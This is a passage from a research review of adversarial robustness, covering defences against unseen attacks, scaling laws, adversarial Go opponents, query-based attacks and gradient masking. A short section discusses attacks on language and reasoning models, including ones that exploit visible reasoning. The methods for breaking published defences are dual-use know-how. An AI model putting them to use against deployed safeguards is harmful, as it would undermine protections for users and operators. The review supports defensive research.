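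The minimum over 180 attacks is a severe test, because one failure at the highest strength determines the score. The averages for each kind of attack show more clearly where protection is missing. Attacks that displace pixels were generally the hardest to resist. The best average over the 20 strengths was 38.48 for Elastic and 50.35 for StAdv, and neither came from one of the three models with the best overall average.

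In a separate experiment with a ResNet trained on perceptual attacks, the average score generally rose over the training epochs, while the worst-case score fell because of the Elastic attack.

A third score, the stability constant, measures how sharply accuracy changes between a training attack and another attack of nearly equal difficulty:

L_α = max |acc(P₁) − acc(P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

P₁ is a training attack, and P₂ is any test attack whose difficulty s differs from that of P₁ by at most α = 3 percentage points. A lower constant is better. The model with the best average had a constant of 1,901, compared with 458 for the runner-up, which had trained only on ℓ2 attacks. Because the differences in the denominator can be tiny, the constant is better for detecting abrupt failures than for ranking models finely.

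### Training within a perceptual distance

If an attacker must keep the change invisible, a defender could try to train on every invisible change at once. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, approximate that set with LPIPS, a distance that compares the activations two pictures produce in an image classifier. In simplified form, the perturbation set is

S(x) = { x′ : ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε }

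where φ(x) is the list of suitably scaled activations. Perceptual adversarial training searches this set for damaging pictures and trains on them. A slight warp can change many pixel values substantially and still produce similar activations, so the set can include warps and colour shifts that an ℓp limit would exclude.

The method assumes that the unseen attack is imperceptible and that the classifier's activations reflect what people notice. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that LPIPS closely approximates the set of imperceptible changes. Even if they are right, the guarantee they are aiming for would not cover visible attacks such as a patch or patterned glasses. In their 2024 paper on resilience, Dai and colleagues made this criticism of research on unseen attacks in general.

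Independent tests showed modest gains from perceptual training. On 100 ImageNet classes, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 26.2% for a ResNet-50 trained this way. They give two figures for the best model trained against ℓp attacks, 22.6% and 25.0%, so the improvement was either 3.6 or 1.2 points. In MultiRobustBench, perceptual training had the second-best worst-case score, but that score was only 3.04. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6%, compared with 88.9% for the model with the best average.

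### Penalising variation in features

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, keep the known attack but add a penalty called variation regularisation:

L = L_adv + λ · 𝔼 [ max over x′, x″ ∈ S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

L_adv is the usual adversarial training loss, S(x) is the known perturbation set, and h gives the model's features or its class scores before conversion into probabilities. The penalty is large if two permitted versions of the same image produce very different values of h. Ordinary adversarial training only requires both versions to receive the right label, so one could lie far inside the correct class's region and the other close to its edge, where a slightly different attack would push it across.

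This approach assumes that if a model's features vary little under the known attack, they will also vary little under the unseen one. That is plausible when the unseen attack makes a somewhat larger change of the same kind, but less so when it alters aspects of the image that the known attack does not change.

For a ResNet-18 trained on ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increased union accuracy over the known and unseen attacks from 0.3% to 9.3%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 88.5% to 85.8%. The improvement also depended on the attack. The penalty had little room to improve accuracy against colour shifts, because they fooled the original model on hardly any images beyond those that the ℓ2 attack already fooled it on.

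The penalty also works with perceptual training. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the combination raised UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 5.6 points. The combination also produced the best worst-case score in MultiRobustBench, the 3.30 mentioned above. Dai and colleagues still conclude in their 2024 paper that researchers understand little about which further attacks a given defence will resist.

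### Training on combinations of semantic changes

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, expect attackers to combine familiar edits. Their generalized adversarial training applies changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, alone and in sequence. During training, the attack uses PGD to adjust the strength of each edit and searches for the most damaging order. Order can matter. For example, if brightening turns a pale area pure white, reducing the contrast afterwards cannot restore the lost detail.

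Hsiung and colleagues report that their models resist all the attacks they tested, both individually and in combination, and outperform models trained only on ℓ∞ changes by a significant margin on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method assumes that a new attack will consist of known components, so it gives no particular reason to expect protection against other kinds of edits.

The edits are also limited because each affects the whole picture in the same way. A rotation has one adjustable number, the angle, whereas an attack that moves each pixel of a 32 × 32 picture separately has 2,048 (a horizontal and a vertical shift for each of the 1,024 pixels). MultiRobustBench, by Dai and colleagues, describes global rotations and hue shifts as weaker than StAdv and ReColor, which optimize the change at each pixel. A network that is robust to global edits therefore still needs to be tested against the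 more flexible versions.

### A larger budget or a new kind of attack

An attack can be new because it is stronger than those used in training or because it changes the image in a different way. Perturbation sets for one norm are nested, so a model that resists every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 on an image also resists every ℓ∞ change of up to 5/255. This guarantee does not extend to rotations, because a rotation that moves a black edge by one pixel onto a white background can change a pixel value by 255 levels, far more than the usual ℓ∞ budgets allow.

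Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, address only the strength of the attack. Models trained at one budget usually do best at that budget and worse at others. Hou and Liu train a single network, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), that receives the budget ε as an additional input and adjusts its features F(x) accordingly:

T(x, ε) = (1 + Γ(ε)) ⊙ F(x) + B(ε)

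A small auxiliary network computes the scaling Γ and the shift B, and ⊙ denotes element-by-element multiplication. Training draws ε at random from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels. The additions increase the number of parameters in a ResNet-18 by 4.6%.

Under 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, TCN's accuracy averaged 74.7% over the five budgets, compared with 71.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the same range. The comparison favours TCN because it was given the true budget, which would be unknown in deployment. With TCN's ε setting fixed at 8/255, its average was 73.1%. TCN also outperformed the other models at budgets of 5, 6 and 7 levels, which were not used in its training but lie between budgets that were.

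Hou and Liu's AutoAttack results contradict their claim that TCN matches or beats the best specialised model at every budget, including under AutoAttack. These are the percentages for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with budgets in brightness levels.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 4 | 90.9 | 85.0 | 79.1 | 63.1 | 31.5 | 69.9 |
| Trained at 8 | 86.4 | 80.9 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 37.5 | 68.2 |
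| TCN, told the budget | 94.6 | 86.4 | 76.0 | 52.8 | 24.5 | 66.8 |

An ordinary model trained at 4 levels beats TCN on average, without any information about the attack. With a ResNet-18, TCN still leads by about 1 point on average, but at 8 levels it scores 25.3%, compared with 31.3% for the specialised model. At that budget, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the score of the WideResNet version of TCN by 22 points and that of the specialised model by only 8, so PGD greatly overstated TCN's robustness.

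None of the image tests used another norm, a rotation or a colour shift. Robustness to larger budgets may not carry over to new kinds of attack. Kang and colleagues had earlier found that raising the ℓ∞ training budget beyond a certain point made their models less robust to other attacks.

### Updating a model after a new attack appears

Once defenders learn how a new attack works, they can fine-tune the model on it, which is the situation the argument for resilience addresses. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) found that plain fine-tuning on new attacks reduces robustness to previous ones, the same kind of forgetting that Jiang and Singh designed RAMP to limit.

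Regularised continual training adds a penalty on how far an attack can move a model's class scores, both in the initial training and in each update. The reason is a simple bound. Suppose the old attack can move the scores for a picture by at most d₁ and the new one by at most d₂. By the triangle inequality, the scores under the two attacks differ by at most d₁ + d₂. If the loss changes by at most K for each unit of change in the scores, then

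| loss under old attack − loss under new attack | ≤ K (d₁ + d₂)

Keeping both distances small therefore prevents the model from doing well against one attack and badly against the other. The defender can reduce d₁ before the new attack appears, but can measure d₂ only afterwards. The losses under the two attacks can also both be high even when the gap between them is small.

The penalty can protect a model against a wider range of attacks, but it can also considerably reduce accuracy on the training attack and on unaltered pictures. In one test, a model trained only on the Kaleidoscope attack classified 84.9% of pictures correctly under that attack, but its average over twelve attacks was 34.6% and its union accuracy was 0%. With the strongest penalty tested, the average rose to 43.3% and union accuracy to 6.0%, while accuracy fell to 65.0% under Kaleidoscope and from 88.1% to 72.0% on unaltered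 pictures. For a model trained on Glitch, however, raising the penalty strength from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the average from 46.3% to 50.7% and left accuracy on unaltered pictures almost unchanged, at about 87%.

A defender who has collected several attacks must also decide how often to train on each. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) introduces calibrated adversarial sampling, a fine-tuning method that treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, which involves choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. Here the options are attacks, and each attack's reward reflects how useful training on it has been, including its effect on robustness to the others. The method has to balance attacks that have recently given high rewards against those rarely used.

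A standard rule for such problems picks the arm with the largest value of

r̄ᵢ + √( 2 ln t / nᵢ )

where r̄ᵢ is the average reward from attack i, nᵢ the number of times the procedure has used it, and t the total number of steps. Suppose that after 100 steps one attack has an average reward of 0.3 from 80 uses, and another has 0.1 from five uses. Their values are about 0.64 and 1.46, so the rule picks the second attack, about which it knows less. Bandit rules can reduce wasted computation and stop training from neglecting an older attack, but they can choose only among attacks that the defender already has.

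### Go programs and newly trained opponents

Repeated updates can also be tested outside image recognition, in the game of Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that an opponent trained to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, could exploit a weakness in it. In the cyclic attack, the opponent leads KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

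In Go, the attacker plays legal moves instead of altering pixels. KataGo's developers responded with a form of adversarial training, adding positions from the attack to the program's training games. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained new opponents against the defended versions. A cyclic attacker that had been trained further won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Another opponent used a different strategy that induced KataGo to give away two stones.

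In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both of these opponents to the training data. The researchers then trained another cyclic attacker, which built a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Both win rates were lower than the original attack had achieved against an undefended KataGo, so the defence made attacks harder and may have reduced their variety. But two rounds of training on known examples had not removed a weakness the developers already knew about, and an attacker could still exploit it with a variation on the same idea.

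## Whether larger models and more computation close the gap

The hope that scale will bring broad robustness combines three claims: that robust accuracy rises as models and datasets grow, that attacks require more computation, and that the gap between attack families narrows. Any of these can be true without the others. If a model's accuracy improves from 50% to 70% under ℓ∞ changes and from 20% to 40% under ℓ1 changes, it is more robust, but the two scores are still 30 points apart. Attacking an image that is still vulnerable may also take no more computation than before.

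### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, always against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. They measured the quality of the pictures by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures that is 0 for a perfect match. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training pictures and q for the FID, their main formula for the loss is

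L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + q)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + q)^0.16

The loss combines errors on unaltered and attacked pictures. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that depends only on the quality of the pictures. A second formula converts the loss into accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, which tends to be about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

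accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

Their best model had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images (300 million distinct, some repeated) with an FID of roughly 1.65. With these values, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, for a loss of 0.695 and a predicted accuracy of about 74%. The model scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous record.

The formulas also show where the remaining errors come from. With an unlimited model and unlimited pictures of the same quality, accuracy levels off at about 84% because the first two terms vanish. Perfect synthetic pictures would raise the ceiling to about 90%, but no amount of scale would remove the remaining error of about 10 points.

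According to the fitted values, ten times as much computation, divided optimally between model and data, closes only about a quarter of the gap between the loss and its estimated minimum. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best model. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

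The ceiling is less certain than the slow approach to it. It lies 16 points above anything the researchers observed, and another formula they fitted to more of the data has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. They also tested only one type of network, and a more efficient design or training method could follow a different curve.

Part of the earlier shortfall came from poor use of computation. With the same training budget, a 79-million-parameter network trained on more images scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for a 267-million-parameter network.

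### People shown the same pictures

Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled the best model. The people were right on about 64%, and scored 25% lower than on the unaltered originals. If they had also classified the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

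The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because people could no longer recognize the labelled class in them. In 39% of these, the attack had made the picture look like a different class, so the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

Without invalid pictures, the model's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The difference is still 17 points, so invalid pictures do not explain why the model does worse than people.

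The human estimate is also generous, because the attack targeted the network and not the people. It comes from only three people, all of whom knew the dataset. The match between their 90% and the predicted ceiling of 90% is suggestive, but the ceiling is an extrapolation to a perfect training set, while the human figure is for pictures made to fool one particular network.

### The leaderboard since 2024

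In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 73.71% model first for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and it had no entries newer than 2024. The best score had risen from 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' method to 59.5% in 2019, 65.9% in 2020 and 71.1% in 2023. MeanSparse, a later entry, adds a filtering step to the 73.71% model and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that step cuts this to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's score. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the leading entry, from 2023, scored 42.67%.

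*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher score outside the leaderboard. The researchers trained vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, on 50 million synthetic pictures. Their smaller transformer scored 71.3% under AutoAttack. A larger one scored 72.2% after the same number of epochs and 75.0% after five times as many.

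These results fit the prediction of slow growth well below the ceiling, but they test it only weakly. The transformer beat the leaderboard's best model by 1.3 points with an architecture the scaling law did not cover. A leaderboard can also stop improving because researchers lose interest in it.

The scores may overstate progress too. According to *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025), synthetic training data helps most on test pictures that closely resemble some of the synthetic ones. Training on as little as 1% of the synthetic data, chosen for its similarity to the test set, gave robustness comparable to training on all of it. Part of the gain from adding data may therefore come from the growing chance that the generator produces near-copies of test pictures. If so, robustness to pictures without such near-copies would rise more slowly than the scaling law suggests.

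### Adversarial training on web-sized data

The strongest evidence that scale helps against attacks not used in training comes from ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a method they call AdvXL to train transformers with up to a billion parameters on about 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. The pictures have no class labels, so the model learns to match each attacked picture to its caption, using a text encoder trained in an earlier project.

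Training in two stages saved computation. The first stage covered 5.12 billion samples and used shrunken images and weak attacks of one or two steps. The second, much shorter stage used full-sized images and three-step attacks. Using full-sized images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

All the models in the table were trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations. The figures are percentages of ImageNet images classified correctly, with AutoAttack at radii of 4/255, 2 and 75.

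| Model | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, tested at 224 pixels | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| The same model, tested at 320 pixels | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| AdvXL, ViT-H | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| AdvXL, ViT-g | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

The largest AdvXL model beat the best earlier results by 11 to 14 points under every norm, including the two it was not trained against. This supports the claim that robust accuracy rises with scale and shows that the gains can carry over to other norms.

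Much less evidence supports the claim that the gap between attack families narrows. The gap between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy fell from 3.2 points for the ConvNeXt tested at 320 pixels to 0.6 for the model trained on a thousand times more data, but the gap between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 accuracy fell only from 25.6 points to 24.3. Union accuracy over the three norms can be at most 46.7%. Testing the ConvNeXt on larger images narrowed its ℓ1 gap more, by 10 points, probably because a fixed ℓ1 budget covers a smaller share of an image with more pixels.

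Training one model against attacks in several norms is still the more direct remedy, and Jiang and Singh's results suggest that scale can help. Neither their experiments nor AdvXL's show how robustness to rotations, warps or patches changes with scale.

Wang and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau in the range they tested. Accuracy under PGD rose from 52.5% in their smallest run to 68.2% for a ViT-H trained on the web data, which used about 77 times as much computation. But larger models needed more varied data to benefit. ViT-H was only 0.2 points more robust than the smaller ViT-L when trained on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points more robust with a dataset ten times as large. At the top of the range, ViT-g used 60% more computation than ViT-H and was about a point more robust.

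Training on synthetic images has since produced a similar score. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. They also found that the training loss began to oscillate at this scale, which led the model to overfit to the attacks it trained on, and they had to develop ways to suppress the problem.

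The amount of training data predicts robustness poorly when data quality varies. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, under six kinds of black-box attack, including random changes, masks and style shifts. Robustness grew with the logarithm of both data and model size, so each further gain required multiplying the scale again. But in the longer version, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the model least affected by common corruptions was trained on only 142 million images. Its error figure was 9.6%, compared with 16.7% to 37.5% for four models trained on 22 billion images. These attacks do not use the model's gradients, so the results are weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who does.

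### The cost of attacking a larger model

Higher robust accuracy means that the attack can find adversarial examples for fewer pictures. Finding those examples can still take little computation. If a network takes ten times as much computation to run, each step of PGD also takes about ten times as much, but the starting amount is tiny.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a 40-step attack on one picture takes about 80 times the computation of classifying it. For their best model, this is roughly 10¹³ operations, which one of the chips in their estimate could do in well under a second. Training the model took more than 100 million times as much computation as the attack. The defender only has to train the model once, but its larger size barely slows an attacker who needs a single adversarial picture. The added computation matters more when the attacker has to attack huge numbers of pictures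 or can only send queries.

Larger models also require more computation from the defender during training. With a ten-step attack on every training image, an adversarial training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Attack and defence in language models

The attacker's computation matters more for language models, because an attacker can keep rewording a request and trying again. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) notes that many modern attacks succeed more often with more computation. A test that fixes the attacker's computation and compares a few model sizes therefore supports only limited conclusions, since a larger model might look safer in the test and then fail against an attacker who uses more.

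A better test of whether scale closes the gap is to increase both the attacker's and the defender's computation. Suppose that doubling the defender's training computation cuts an attack's success rate from 40% to 30%, but doubling the attacker's computation then raises it to 45%. The attack now succeeds more often than it did at the start, even though the model has become more robust to the original attack. The opposite could also happen, with the defender gaining more than the attacker. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* points out that few researchers in either vision or language have explicitly studied this balance. Evidence that newer models better resist a fixed set of attacks does not show which side benefits more when both use more computation.

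### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can also spend more computation when the model answers, by letting a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before it replies. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, without any adversarial training for the tasks. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the share of successful attempts approached zero. There were important exceptions, and the researchers also found new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

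A low success rate per attempt means an attacker needs more attempts, but it doesn't make an attack impossible. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Longer reasoning also uses more of the defender's computation on every request, including harmless ones.

Extra reasoning seems to help more when the model is already robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the benefit is larger when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training brings attacked inputs closer to that data, so an adversarially trained model can apply its safety instructions to them, while an undefended model may misread the input however long it reasons. Consistent with this, less robust models also benefited from extra reasoning when the attacks were weaker. The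 experiments included white-box attacks on images. If the hypothesis is right, extra reasoning can supplement adversarial training but cannot replace it, and it should help least against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

Extra reasoning can even make a model less robust. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also resist attacks better when they reason for longer. But this result assumes that the attacker cannot access the intermediate steps. When the attacker could access them, more reasoning consistently reduced robustness. Hiding the steps does not fully solve the problem, since attackers may be able to extract them or exploit the tools a model uses while reasoning.

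This limits the defence especially for open-weight models, because anyone who runs such a model on their own machine can read all of its reasoning and decide how long it reasons.

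## What an attacker gains by reading the weights

An attacker who can read a classifier's weights but cannot change the deployed copy chooses from the same set of perturbations as one who can only send queries. The attacker's knowledge does not affect whether that set contains an adversarial example, so reading the weights can make one easier to find but cannot create one. It also lets the attacker study a defence and work out how to get round it.

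### The cost of one gradient

With the weights, one forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the exact gradient of the loss for every pixel. An attacker who sees only the class scores can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here h is a small number and eᵢ is a change of 1 to only the i-th value. This method, two-sided finite differences, takes two queries per value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient takes 6,144 queries. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values and takes 301,056 queries.

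PGD computes a new gradient at every step, so without the weights, twenty steps on the larger picture would take about 6 million queries, or nearly 17 hours at 100 queries a second. An attacker who has the weights would need 20 forward and 20 backward passes. Scionis and colleagues, who count each forward or backward pass as a query, report that AutoAttack uses up to 7,566 queries per picture. A single finite-difference gradient for a CIFAR-10 picture would take about four fifths as many.

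### Sampling, labels and substitute models

Attackers rarely need to pay this price, because an attack can succeed with a rough gradient. One way to save queries is to change whole blocks of pixels together. With blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, the larger picture has only 2,352 values to test, which takes 4,704 queries. Another is to change all the values at once in a random direction u, and to average over n such directions:

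ĝ = (1/n) Σⱼ uⱼ · [ L(x + h·uⱼ) − L(x − h·uⱼ) ] / 2h

In the linear example with 1,000 inputs, the exact gradient let an ℓ∞ attacker shift the score by 1.0. Finding that gradient by finite differences would take 2,000 queries. An attacker who instead averages 100 random directions uses 200 queries and gets the sign right for about 62% of the inputs, which shifts the score by about 0.25. Over many steps, the gap between the exact and estimated attacks narrows because the errors in the estimates partly cancel while the useful parts add up.

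Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient, and its limit of 5,000 queries is lower than the number needed for one finite-difference gradient on CIFAR-10.

If the model returns only a label, the attacker cannot see whether a small change has brought the picture closer to an error. The attacker can instead start from a picture of another class and move it towards the original until the label changes. Halving the interval between the two pictures ten times locates this point to within about a thousandth of the distance between them. The boundary attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2018, then moves along the decision boundary in small steps to get closer to the original. Label-only attacks usually need more queries than attacks that use scores, because each answer contains less information.

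An attacker who builds an adversarial example on a substitute model may need only one query to the target, but success depends on how similar the two models are. The attacker can also start from that example and improve it with further queries to the target.

| What the attacker has | Method | Queries to the deployed CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Exact gradients on a private copy | One, to submit the finished picture |
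| Class scores | Finite differences | 6,144 for each gradient |
| Class scores | Random directions | Two for each direction |
| Class scores | Square Attack | Up to 5,000 in total |
| Labels only | Search along the decision boundary | Usually more than with scores |
| A substitute model | Exact gradients on the substitute | One for each attempt, which may fail |

For an ordinary classifier, reading the weights mainly saves the attacker queries. This matters most when a service charges for queries or blocks accounts that send thousands of similar pictures. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that attacks without gradients are often enough to break a defence, although attacks that use the weights often do better.

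### Gradient masking

Exact gradients help an attacker only if they lead to adversarial examples. Gradient masking prevents this, so a model can look robust under PGD and still fail under another attack.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) sets out three causes, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had identified in their 2018 study of obfuscated gradients:

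- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. If a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels, its output is a staircase whose slope is zero almost everywhere.
- Stochastic gradients depend on random choices that the defence makes for each input. One gradient then describes only one of many possible versions of the model.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use. In a two-class network with 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once its score leads by about 17, and the computed gradient of the loss can then be zero.

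Attackers who know the defence can get round each of these. For shattered gradients they use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real rounding step in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth function in the backward pass. The simplest replacement treats the output as equal to the input, which works because rounding changes the picture only slightly. For stochastic gradients they use expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over m random draws r₁, …, r_m:

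g = (1/m) Σₖ ∇ₓL( f(x, rₖ), y )

Averaging over 100 draws cuts the random error about tenfold. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) describes attacking the raw class scores instead of the probabilities when gradients vanish. This defeated defensive distillation, an early defence that made networks extremely confident. The paper also describes adding a little random noise at the start of an attack, which can get round a loss surface distorted only near the original picture.

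Masking can also be accidental. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in fully differentiable models with no rounding or compression step. It also found that choosing randomly among diverse models could make PGD without averaging fail, although AutoAttack remained effective.

Several signs reveal masking:

1. A one-step attack does as well as an attack with many steps.
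2. An attack without gradients, or a transferred attack, does better than PGD on the model itself.
3. Measured accuracy rises when the attacker gets a larger budget, although true robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same.
4. Accuracy remains above zero when the attacker may change the picture without limit.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies some of this advice to defences that clean the images given to vision-language models. Its adaptive attack runs 60 steps through the defence with BPDA. Extending the attack to 180 steps tests whether it had converged, and a second check tests that accuracy does not rise with the budget.

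These signs are better at exposing a bad evaluation than at confirming a good one. *REGroup* (2020), for example, argues that its defence does not mask gradients, since it also did well against three gradient-free attacks. This is useful evidence, but gradient-free attacks can fail for reasons other than a robust defence, such as too few queries. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also objects that most tests give a yes-or-no answer, although masking is a matter of degree.

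### How published defences failed

Researchers have repeatedly broken defences whose designers had reported high robustness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces the pattern to 2017, when Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and adaptive attacks at least partly defeated all seven.

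Designers of later defences knew about this problem, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen defences published since 2018. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), all thirteen had already undergone adaptive evaluation, so the attacks in those evaluations must have been too weak or poorly suited to the defence. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes one case in which an additional log-softmax step had weakened the gradients.

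By 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. The count can't be used as a failure rate, because researchers choose which defences to attack and have little reason to publish an attack that fails. Among defences without proofs of robustness, adversarial training is the main one that later analysis has not shown to be ineffective.

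Purification has had less success. A diffusion-based purifier adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a generative model, which is meant to remove the attacker's change too. The attacker has to compute gradients through this long, random process. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites work by Kassis and colleagues, who found errors in earlier gradient calculations and too few random draws in earlier tests. When they corrected both, the defence's robustness collapsed, even with a majority vote over several purified versions. *Auto-ART* also cites evidence that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain training settings.

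The choice of test matters particularly for purification. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) used AutoAttack to generate adversarial images against a fixed ImageNet classifier and then purified them, which it describes as a non-adaptive transfer setting. This measures how well purification removes changes that were made without taking it into account, but an attacker who knows about the purifier can look for changes that survive it.

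### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" in 2024. It makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds random noise and other changes, and feeds the copies to one network. Small classifiers attached to different layers of the network each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores:

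1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. Subtract each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores.
3. For each class, output the third-highest of the remaining scores.

The rule is meant to stop one badly fooled layer from deciding the answer. The designers claimed robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The defence also needed little compute, and its gradients looked meaningful. An attack that started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat" produced cat-like features. Robust models often have such gradients, so gradient masking seemed unlikely.

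Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the designers' public code. They plotted the loss around a test image and found sharp spikes where a gradient search easily gets stuck. Holding the random choices constant made the loss surface much smoother.

They also ran a unit test devised by Zimmermann and colleagues. The test retrains the last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and then runs the original attack. A sound attack should find all of these examples, but the original evaluation succeeded on only 60%.

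Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack from existing techniques. They replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked this easier version, and transferred the resulting images to the full defence. They used EoT to handle the randomness. They also used more steps, up to 100 random draws per gradient, and a different loss. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
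|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| With transfer from the version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| With EoT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The transfer step produced the largest drop on CIFAR-10, over 21 points. An attacker who can only send queries could not have removed CrossMax from the target, but could have trained a similar network without it. Most of the defence's apparent robustness came from gradients that were hard to follow.

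The test used only 100 images per dataset, and results varied by a few points between runs, but neither can explain a fall from 62% to 11%. Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger models behind the 72% claim, because the designers had not released them.

The re-evaluation also needed correcting, because an earlier version by some of the same researchers had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. For the corrected PGD attack, the researchers saved the finished pictures to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original defence and data, so anyone can check the size of each change without trusting the attack code.

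### Searching for the smallest change

AutoAttack tests whether an error exists within a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes one:

minimise ‖δ‖_p such that the model misclassifies x + δ

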